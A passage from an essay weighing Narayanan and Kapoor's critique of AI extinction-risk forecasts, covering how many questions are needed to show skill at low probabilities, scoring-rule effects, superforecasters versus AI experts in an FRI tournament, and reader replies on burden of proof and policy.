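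Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster could feasibly build a record long enough to show skill at very low probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know every event's true probability and report it, except that the second never answers below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. To have a 95% chance of scoring better, the first forecaster would need about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. These numbers grow as 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁴ respectively, where ε is the second forecaster's lowest answer, here 0.01.

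The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. That project would be large but not unreasonable, and FRI is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts. But someone who is good at forecasting rare floods and coups may still not be good at forecasting AI extinction.

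Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Besides the selection effect among AI experts, they argue that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This argument is weaker for the tournament's superforecasters, because few of them had attended an effective altruism meetup.

They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. But they explain in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible should answer about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range but is also the right probability given what that person knows.

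If people insist on using the numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. FRI later scored the tournament and found the two groups equally accurate, which removes much of the reason for that preference. The results on the AI questions favor the experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, since a good record on some milestones is evidence about forecasts of others, but they warn that the results can mean less than they seem to. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams. The same objection applies to using the tournament's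 benchmark results to measure how well people understand AI risk.

### Replies to the case

A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high.

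They answer that the burden of proof isn't equal, because people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify the restriction. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but a government still has to judge how likely disaster is. If it leaves AI alone until someone proves it is dangerous, it is acting as if the danger were small, whether or not it estimates the probability.

The spread of estimates is a better reason for caution. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Officials may also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A policymaker who knows a group's median but not the spread or the forecasters' reasons could easily be misled.

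Another reader argued that low forecasts of AI catastrophe would no longer apply if governments took them as a reason not to respond to early harm. Many superforecasters gave low numbers because they expected governments and companies to respond. An asteroid forecast can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, which shows how much danger there would be if nobody acted. This is much harder to do for AI because developers already work on making their systems controllable so they can sell them. Forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore include some assumption about how hard people will try to prevent it.
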